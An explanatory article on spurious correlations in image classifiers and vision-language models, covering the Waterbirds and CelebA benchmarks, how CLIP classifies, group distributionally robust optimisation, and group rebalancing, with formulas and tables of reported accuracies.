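# Debiasing methods built for whole images and single-modality models, and their limits in vision-language models

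## Spurious correlations and how vision-language models classify images

An image classifier learns from examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It can learn to use anything in the examples that helps predict the class, including things that have nothing to do with what the class means. For example, most photographs of ducks contain water, so a classifier trained on them may come to rely on the water, and it will then do badly on a duck in a meadow.

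The link between water and ducks is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. The water is the spurious attribute, and the bird is the core feature, the one that makes the label correct. A model takes a shortcut when it uses a spurious correlation to reach its answer. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck et al., 2024) cites models that relied on chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays, and others that relied on surgical skin markings to detect melanoma. A chest tube treats a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on one is likely to miss patients who have not been treated yet.

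Researchers developed the best-known remedies for spurious correlations in ordinary classifiers, which take an image and return a class. Vision-language models, which combine images with text, also learn spurious correlations, but they train on different data and produce their answers differently. How much of the older work applies to them depends on these differences.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

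The standard test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows a bird cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto a background from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

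A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes in the training set:

| Group | Training images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

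The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all *n* training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Every image has the same weight in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land have only 1.2% of the total weight, and a model can do very badly on them with little effect on the average loss.

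A rule that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on the other 240, which make up two entire groups. Average accuracy hides this failure almost completely, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero for the background rule.

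Real networks usually fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but 60.0% in the worst group. The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on the two backgrounds (2,255 landbirds on each, 642 waterbirds on each), which makes the rare groups large enough to measure. To compute the average, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. With the same weights, the background rule would score 95.0%, so the network's average is only 2.3 points better than ignoring the bird altogether. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem because it was 100% even in the worst group. A network of this size can fit the few exceptions one by one.

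*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a more complete failure, in which ERM classifiers had an accuracy of about 50% averaged over the groups and almost 0% in the worst group. They were nearly perfect on the majority groups and wrong on nearly everything else, as the background rule would be.

CelebA, the other dataset common in this literature, contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. Hair colour is the core feature and gender is the spurious attribute. The training set has 71,629 photographs of women without blond hair, 66,874 of men without blond hair, 22,880 of blond women and only 1,387 of blond men.

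The correlation differs from the one in Waterbirds. A model that labeled every woman "blond" and every man "not blond" would be right just 55.1% of the time, since most of the women are not blond either. But 2.0% of the men are blond, compared with 24.2% of the women, so being male is strong evidence against the label, and a model loses little average accuracy if it never labels a man "blond". Sagawa and colleagues' network, trained with ERM, reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

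The groups also depend on which attribute someone chose to annotate. *DDB* (2025) points out that long hair also correlates with blond hair in CelebA, but the usual four groups don't account for hair length.

### How CLIP matches images and text

Most research on spurious correlations in vision-language models uses CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a contrastive vision-language model, which means it places images and texts in one embedding space and matches them by similarity. Its image encoder and text encoder turn images and captions into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained the original version on 400 million image-caption pairs.

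Training goes batch by batch. For a batch of *N* pairs the encoders produce *N* image vectors $I_1, \dots, I_N$ and *N* text vectors $T_1, \dots, T_N$. The inner product $\langle I_j, T_k \rangle$ scores how well image *j* fits caption *k*, which gives an *N*-by-*N* table of scores with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss, which Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, write in an equivalent form, is

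$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_k,T_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

The fraction in the left-hand sum is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption for image *j*, out of all the captions in the batch. The fraction in the right-hand sum is the probability that it gives to the correct image for caption *j*, out of all the images in the batch. The loss is small when both probabilities are close to one. The model also learns the temperature τ, which controls how strongly differences in scores affect the probabilities. Over many batches, training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

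This formula contains no class labels. The only supervision is which caption came with which image, and captions leave things out. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces CLIP's spurious correlations to these omissions. The caption "a photo of a landbird" does not mention the forest behind the bird. If most pictures with that kind of caption show a forest, the model can lower its loss by placing the caption near forest features as well as bird features. The caption is then close to pictures of forests in general, including those with a waterbird. The paper's proof that this biases the prediction assumes an extreme case, in which the caption makes the background almost certain. Web data are presumably messier, but a weaker association between caption and background can still cause some bias.

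Once trained, CLIP can do zero-shot classification: choosing the class whose text description lies closest to the image, with no classifier trained for the task. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector $u_c$. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector *v*. The prediction is the class with the highest cosine similarity:

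$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \frac{v^{\top}u_c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u_c\rVert}$$

Changing the set of classes only takes new prompts. For CelebA, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) used prompts that described one class as a person with "golden" or "platinum blonde" hair, and the other as a person with "black", "brown" or "grey" hair, among others.

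Zero-shot CLIP has different weaknesses from a classifier trained on the dataset. On Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues measured a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) at 88.6% average accuracy but only 27.6% in the worst group, far below the ERM-trained ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, CLIP did better than the ResNet-50 in the worst group, with 74.0% against 41.1%, and averaged 80.5%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the CelebA result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that CLIP did not learn the dataset's link between gender and hair colour from contrastive pretraining. They also found that CLIP has shortcuts of its own, such as relying on the presence of a baby to recognise a pacifier.

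Larger models do not reliably handle spurious correlations better. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models zero-shot. Parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general benchmark of 1,000 classes, and 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On UrbanCars, which contains composite car pictures with two spurious attributes at once, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

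### Models that write their answers

A generative vision-language model takes images and text and answers in free text. In the LLaVA model, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, a learned matrix projects these into the space that a language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar design at a larger scale, with a small neural network in place of the matrix and language models of up to 235 billion parameters. Most generative vision-language models reuse a frozen image encoder, usually CLIP's, according to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), so a confusion in CLIP's image features can carry over to them.

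The output is a sentence or a phrase, so someone has to decide which class it stands for. That decision alone can change the score considerably. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-OneVision a list of all 1,000 ImageNet class names to choose from, and it sometimes answered with a name not on the list. Its accuracy was 43.4% when those answers were counted as errors and 52.7% when they were matched to the nearest name on the list.

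### Four settings

Evidence about spurious correlations comes from four settings, and a remedy that works in one of them may lack what it needs in another.

- A classifier with labels. Every training image has a class label, and in the benchmarks it has a group label too. The ResNet-50 on Waterbirds is the usual example.
- A pretrained CLIP used zero-shot. Nobody trains anything for the task. Sarridis and colleagues note that this leaves no stage for a task-specific correction, so whatever the pretraining data put into the embeddings reaches the user directly. The user can still change the prompts or adjust the vectors afterwards.
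- A CLIP fine-tuned on image-caption pairs. Pretrained CLIP is often weak in specialised fields, so people continue its training on their own data. Varma and colleagues give the examples of chest X-rays with physicians' reports, pathology images with text, and fashion products with captions. These datasets can be too small to bring the robustness that comes with web-scale data. They also have no class labels and no group labels, only free text.
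- A generative model. The question is part of the input and the answer has no fixed form, so a "class" may not exist until somebody defines one for the evaluation.

Some experiments fall between these. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Waterbirds by writing the labels into caption templates. The model trains on image-caption pairs, but the class and background of every example are known, so methods that need groups can still run. A good result in this setting is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a method would work on X-rays and physicians' reports.

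### Whole images and single modalities

Varma and colleagues study fine-tuned CLIP. Their running example is a dataset of captioned animal pictures in which butterflies usually appear with flowers. The model may learn to associate the image features of a flower with the word "butterfly". It then fails at test time on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with flowers. These two groups correspond to the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water, except that nobody has recorded which pictures contain flowers.

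They objected that earlier debiasing methods work mainly "at the global image-level" and that most are designed for "unimodal settings".

A whole-image method acts only on entire images, by labelling, weighting, sampling or grouping them. One example is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It can give images of butterflies without flowers more influence on training, but no term in its objective refers to the flowers. A region-level method scores or trains on parts of an image separately. Spurious correlations are usually defined in terms of parts of an image, even when the method acts on whole images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) splits each image into a core component and a spurious one, which in Waterbirds are the bird region and the background,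 but then aims to balance groups of whole images.

A single-modality method is designed for a model that takes one kind of input, either images or text. A year before Varma and colleagues, Yang and colleagues made a similar complaint, that the earlier training strategies all dealt with unimodal models. This describes what the methods were designed for and does not show that they fail on other models. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO on images and also on a language task, in which the model judged whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" were the spurious attribute. They redefined the groups for this task and kept the objective. The same objective might well work on image-caption pairs, provided someone can assign each pair to a group.

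A debiasing method can operate on whole images without being limited to a single modality, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues' method uses both of CLIP's encoders and can express the spurious attribute in words, but its losses pull together and push apart the vectors of entire images and captions. Researchers could also build a region-level method for an image-only classifier. So when an older method does poorly on a fine-tuned CLIP, either property might be responsible, and researchers can find out which only by changing one while holding the other fixed.

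## Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss of the worst group. The objective already existed when Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks. They found that it often made little difference by itself, and worked out what it had to be combined with to help.

### The worst-case objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) deals with the possibility that a model will meet a different mix of data in use from the one it trained on. The developer chooses a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the parameters that do best on the worst of them:

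$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

The result depends heavily on $\mathcal{Q}$. One well-studied choice contains every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data, which allows almost any moderate reweighting of individual examples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this achieves very little in classification. If the loss counts errors, the worst reweighting moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and the resulting error depends only on how many examples are misclassified. So the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data also has the lowest worst-case error. On Waterbirds, this kind of DRO would select the background rule, which is wrong on 5% of the images, over a classifier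 that is wrong on 6% of every group.

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) describe a related problem with text. The worst-case set of sentences in a large corpus is mostly odd or ungrammatical sentences, and a language model optimised for that set gives nonsense too much probability. They therefore reweighted only whole topics. Hu and colleagues also considered only distribution shifts with a known structure.

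Sagawa and colleagues build the structure from prior knowledge of the spurious correlation. They treat the training data as a mixture of *m* groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every possible mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g=1\Big\}$$

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group *g*. The expected loss under a mixture is $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can never exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is there. The search over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to a comparison of *m* numbers:

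$$\sup_{q}\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gL_g(\theta)=\max_{g}L_g(\theta)$$

During training, $L_g$ is estimated as the average loss over the group's training examples. ERM minimises the same weighted sum, but fixes each group's weight at its share of the training set.

The loss on the worst group is an upper limit on the average loss for any mixture of the groups, so the developer does not have to predict how often waterbirds will turn up on land. This protection covers only mixtures of the chosen groups and does not extend to birds on city streets.

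### The algorithm

To minimise the maximum group loss, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight $q_g$ for every group and change the weights gradually. Oren and colleagues' algorithm roughly amounted to training on the worst group alone at each step, picking the topics with the highest average loss so far. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

1. Choose a group *g* at random, with equal probability for each, and draw one example from it.
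2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size. Then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, with the gradient multiplied by the group's new weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$.

The rule for the weights is called exponentiated gradient ascent. The weights move to increase the weighted loss while the parameters move to decrease it. In practice training uses batches, and Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, write the same update for the losses of all the groups at once:

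$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\exp(\eta_qL_g)}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\exp(\eta_qL_{g'})}$$

Take four equal weights, a step size of 0.5 (large, to make the change visible) and some invented losses for the Waterbirds groups:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.6 | 0.25 | 2.23 | 0.37 |
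| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.19 |

The four factors add up to 5.95, and since the old weights were equal, each new weight is the factor divided by 5.95. The weighted loss rises from 0.70 to 0.89, and waterbirds on land have twice as much influence on the next gradient step as landbirds on land. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, waterbirds on land would hold 97% of the weight. Normally the losses change, because the model improves on the group with the most weight, and then another group's weight starts to grow faster. The update does not use group size, so a small group gains weight only while its loss is high.

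Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, so that every local minimum is also a global one. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group loss of the parameters, averaged over *T* steps, and the lowest worst-group loss that any parameters can reach. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

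where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. It also grows with the number of groups. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the algorithm needs a number of samples of order $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, brought this down to $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$, close to the theoretical minimum. That matters little with four groups and more with dozens.

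Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the guarantee does not cover them, and only experiments support using the algorithm to train them. The time per epoch (one pass through the training data) differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

### Why a perfect fit defeats the method

The experiments used a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language network, on the text dataset MultiNLI. Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences and often used negation in the contradictions, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a cue for the label "contradiction". Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence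 follows from the first and contains a negation word, has only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

With the usual training settings, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% worst-group test accuracy on CelebA. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ERM.

The reason is that these networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. If the loss is close to zero on every training example, it is also close to zero on average and in every group. The model is then nearly optimal under both objectives, and group DRO, which controls only the training loss, has almost nothing left to correct. The errors appear only on new data. In their conference slides, Sagawa and colleagues report that the ERM network's test error on Waterbirds was 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land.

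Waterbirds is a partial exception. Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy under the usual settings, against 60.0% for ERM, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. This gap is consistent with the argument about zero loss. Any model that fits all the training data perfectly satisfies both objectives, but many different models may do so, and the group weights could influence which one training arrives at.

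*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) identified conditions under which the example weights do not affect the final model. Consider a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained on the squared error. Whatever the weights, every gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one of the points these steps can reach fits all the examples, so the weights change the path of training but not the parameters it converges to. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

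The paper extends the result to very wide neural networks. It also shows that the direction of the parameters converges to the same limit for linear classifiers with the logistic loss. The proofs assume that training continues for a very long time and that no example's weight approaches zero. A ResNet-50 trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds meets these conditions only approximately, which may be why the weights still made some difference.

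### Strong penalties and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues used two methods to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The first, an ℓ2 penalty, adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss, which penalises large parameters and leaves the network less able to memorise exceptions. They raised λ from the standard 0.0001 for a ResNet-50 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second, early stopping, ends training before the network can memorise them. They trained the image models for one epoch, compared with 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA in the standard runs, and BERT for three epochs, compared with 20.

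Test accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Regularisation | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
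| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, regularisation without group DRO lowers accuracy on the worst group. When a network cannot fit every training example, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under ERM, errors in the rare groups add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, while group DRO correctly classified 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's better training result carried over to new images.

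The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where ℓ2 penalties from 0.01 to 10 gave results similar to or worse than no penalty, and only early stopping helped. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) suggests that the choice of regulariser may not matter much. In its experiments on five datasets, adding random noise to the gradients gave group DRO and two reweighting methods similar or slightly better worst-group accuracy than the ℓ2 penalty.

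Zhai and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks, a penalty that still lets the training loss become tiny also leaves the model close to the one ERM produces. The penalty changes the model substantially only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

They are also pessimistic about regularised versions outside the standard benchmarks, citing large comparisons on real-world data in which DRO and reweighting mostly failed to beat ERM, even with early stopping. One of these is WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications. Bartelds and colleagues cite the same benchmark as evidence that group DRO outperforms other approaches when the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. Both readings can be right because WILDS also contains other kinds of shift, such as test data from sources absent in training. Waterbirds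 and CelebA are close to the best case for the method because the test groups all occur in training and the researchers know which spurious attribute to divide the data by.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the penalised group DRO model on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Ideally, training would minimise each group's test loss, which is its training loss plus a generalisation gap $\delta_g$. Nobody can measure the gap from the training data alone, so Sagawa and colleagues estimate it from the number of training examples $n_g$ in the group:

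$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\left\{\hat{L}_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the group's average training loss, and *C* is a constant chosen on validation data. The form $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ comes from standard bounds on overfitting. The extra term affects which group counts as the worst in group DRO, whereas in ERM it would be a constant and change nothing.

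On Waterbirds the best value was *C* = 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the small group keeps gaining weight relative to the large one until its training loss is 0.24 lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting errors by more than a third, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With *C* = 4 the adjustment was too large, and performance on the larger groups got worse. On CelebA the gain was small, from 86.7% to 87.8%. The gaps between training and test accuracy varied less across groups there, and even the smallest group has 1,387 images.

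In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), the bounds on how well group DRO generalises also depend on the least represented groups, both in training and when a developer uses worst-group validation loss to choose settings. Collecting more images of landbirds on land would therefore do little to improve these guarantees.

### Comparison with upweighting

Importance weighting is a simpler way to help rare groups: it gives each example a fixed weight. Its usual form here, upweighting, sets the weight in inverse proportion to the size of the group, so a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues achieved the same effect by sampling every group equally often. They tuned each method's penalty strength and stopping time separately, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. This makes the comparison fairer than the one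 in the previous table, where ERM sometimes ran with settings that suited it badly.

Test accuracies, in percent, with standard deviations for the worst group:

| Dataset | Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 ± 1.9 |
| Waterbirds | Upweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 ± 1.3 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.9 | 47.8 ± 3.7 |
| CelebA | Upweighting | 92.9 | 83.3 ± 2.8 |
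| CelebA | Group DRO | 92.9 | 88.9 ± 2.3 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 82.8 | 66.4 ± 1.6 |
| MultiNLI | Upweighting | 81.2 | 64.8 ± 1.6 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 ± 1.4 |

On the image datasets, upweighting achieves most of the improvement. Group DRO leads it by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, which is about 2 and 1.5 standard deviations of the difference, respectively, if the errors are independent. Group DRO also had the group-size adjustment available, which upweighting did not. This is therefore fairly weak evidence that adaptive weights are better than fixed ones, and later work on rebalancing gives more reason for doubt.

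On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting had a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues attribute upweighting's result to too much emphasis on the rare group at the expense of the others. Fixed weights depend only on group size, but a small group may be easy to learn. Group DRO would reduce that group's weight once its loss was low.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex, there is always a fixed weighting of the groups for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss. Without convexity this can fail, and they give a counterexample with two data points. One parameter setting, θ*, has a loss of 0.6 on both points. Two others, θ₁ and θ₂, each have a low loss on a different point and a loss of 1.0 on the other. If the low loss is zero, θ₁ and θ₂ average 0.5 under equal weights and beat θ*, and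 under unequal weights one of them does better still. No choice of weights therefore selects θ*, even though it has the lowest worst-case loss of the three.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, think this matters less in practice. They prove that, under mild conditions, any local minimum of the DRO objective is a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of some weighted average loss, whether or not the loss is convex. That point might be a maximum of the weighted loss, as can happen in cases like the counterexample. But large networks seem to train in regions where the loss has almost no downward curvature, which makes such cases unlikely, and the usual DRO algorithms would fail to find the solution in those cases anyway. They conclude that running such an algorithm is not substantially different in practice from minimising a well-chosen weighted average.

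Good weights are hard to choose because, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, the right weights depend on the solution, so finding them means solving the DRO problem first. If Słowik and Bottou are right, group DRO is mainly a convenient way to search for good weights, and a developer who found them by other means would lose little by not using it.

### Groups of unequal difficulty

A group can have a high loss because the model has not learned it well enough, because its examples are hard, or because of how the loss is calculated. Group DRO handles all three cases as if they were the first. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group whose pictures come from bad cameras. Training cannot bring this group's loss down to the level of the others, so group DRO keeps focusing on it, which improves its results slightly and makes those of the other groups much worse. Słowik and Bottou recommend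 subtracting a calibration constant from each group's loss, for instance the lowest loss that the same kind of model reaches when trained on that group alone. The group-size adjustment is similar, but its constant depends on how much data the group has.

Oren and colleagues had already needed such a correction for text. News stories are harder to predict than restaurant reviews, and with the ordinary loss their model concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. They subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent unpredictability, which they took from a simple model of word pairs. After training on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news, the corrected method had a perplexity on reviews 5.5 points lower than ordinary training, which had reached 43. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

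The problem can do a lot of damage in speech recognition. Bartelds and colleagues trained models on sets of six languages, treating each language as a group. The standard loss for this task tends to grow with the length of a recording, and in one set the Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the model transcribed best. Compared with a baseline without group DRO, the method raised the error rate of the worst language in seven of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. For long stretches of training, it gave almost all the weight to a single language.

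Their fix makes a group's weight grow more slowly the larger it already is, and compares losses on batches of similar total length. It lowered the worst-performing language's error rate in every setting. Zhang and colleagues propose preventing one group from dominating by minimising the average loss of the *k* worst groups instead of the loss of the single worst.

This is a smaller concern in Waterbirds and CelebA, where every group has the same two-class task and the same loss function. It could matter more in models that process or produce text, where length and wording also affect the loss.

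### What the method needs

Group DRO requires a class label and a group label for every training example. Developers also need group labels on the validation data, because they choose the penalty, the stopping time and *C* by worst-group accuracy. The trained network can make predictions without group labels, because it never receives them as input. Tuning was easier on Waterbirds than it would usually be, because the validation set, unlike the training set, has each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

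In an appendix, they test the method with imperfect group labels. For CelebA they replaced the gender annotation with a related one, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes that were not part of the problem: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Five yes-or-no attributes and one yes-or-no label give 64 groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

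So the labels can be quite rough, though this is a single experiment and lipstick is a close proxy for gender in celebrity photographs. Someone still had to suspect the right kind of attribute and annotate it in all 162,770 training images. The experiment does not show how the method would perform if the annotations missed the spurious attribute altogether.

The method can be applied to data other than images because its objective and weight update use only a loss and a group number for each example. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists uses in healthcare, recommendation systems and language processing. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) uses census records, with groups that combine race and income.

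Sagawa and colleagues' tests each used a single modality and a closed set of two or three labels. Even MultiNLI, whose examples have two halves, is entirely text. A closed set lets developers list the groups in advance by combining every label with every value of the attribute. Free-text captions have no such set of labels. CLIP's training loss also fits the formula less neatly, because group DRO assumes that each example has its own loss, whereas the loss for an image-caption pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. A developer could average these losses by group and run the same update, but each group's weight would then depend partly on which other pairs were in its batches.

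## Rebalancing data, retraining the last layer and seeking invariance

Group DRO adjusts group weights throughout training. Słowik and Bottou argue that a well-chosen fixed weighting would do about as well, so simpler methods may be worth trying. Researchers tested several alternatives between 2019 and 2023. Most still need information beyond the class labels, such as group labels for a small balanced set or a record of where each example came from.

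### Balancing the groups

A developer can balance the groups in two ways. Reweighting, or upweighting, draws examples from every group equally often during training. Subsampling randomly discards examples before training until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 images in each group, or 224 of the original 4,795. On CelebA it leaves 3.4% of the photographs, and on MultiNLI 4.4% of the sentence pairs.

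Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both with group DRO on these three datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the model sorts into toxic and non-toxic. The spurious attribute there is a mention of a gender, race, religion or sexual orientation: comments with such a mention are about twice as likely to be toxic. For each method they tried 50 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tried balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels in the training data. Worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

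| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Subsampled classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighted classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

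Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling the groups averages 82.2%, while reweighting them and group DRO each average 81.3%.

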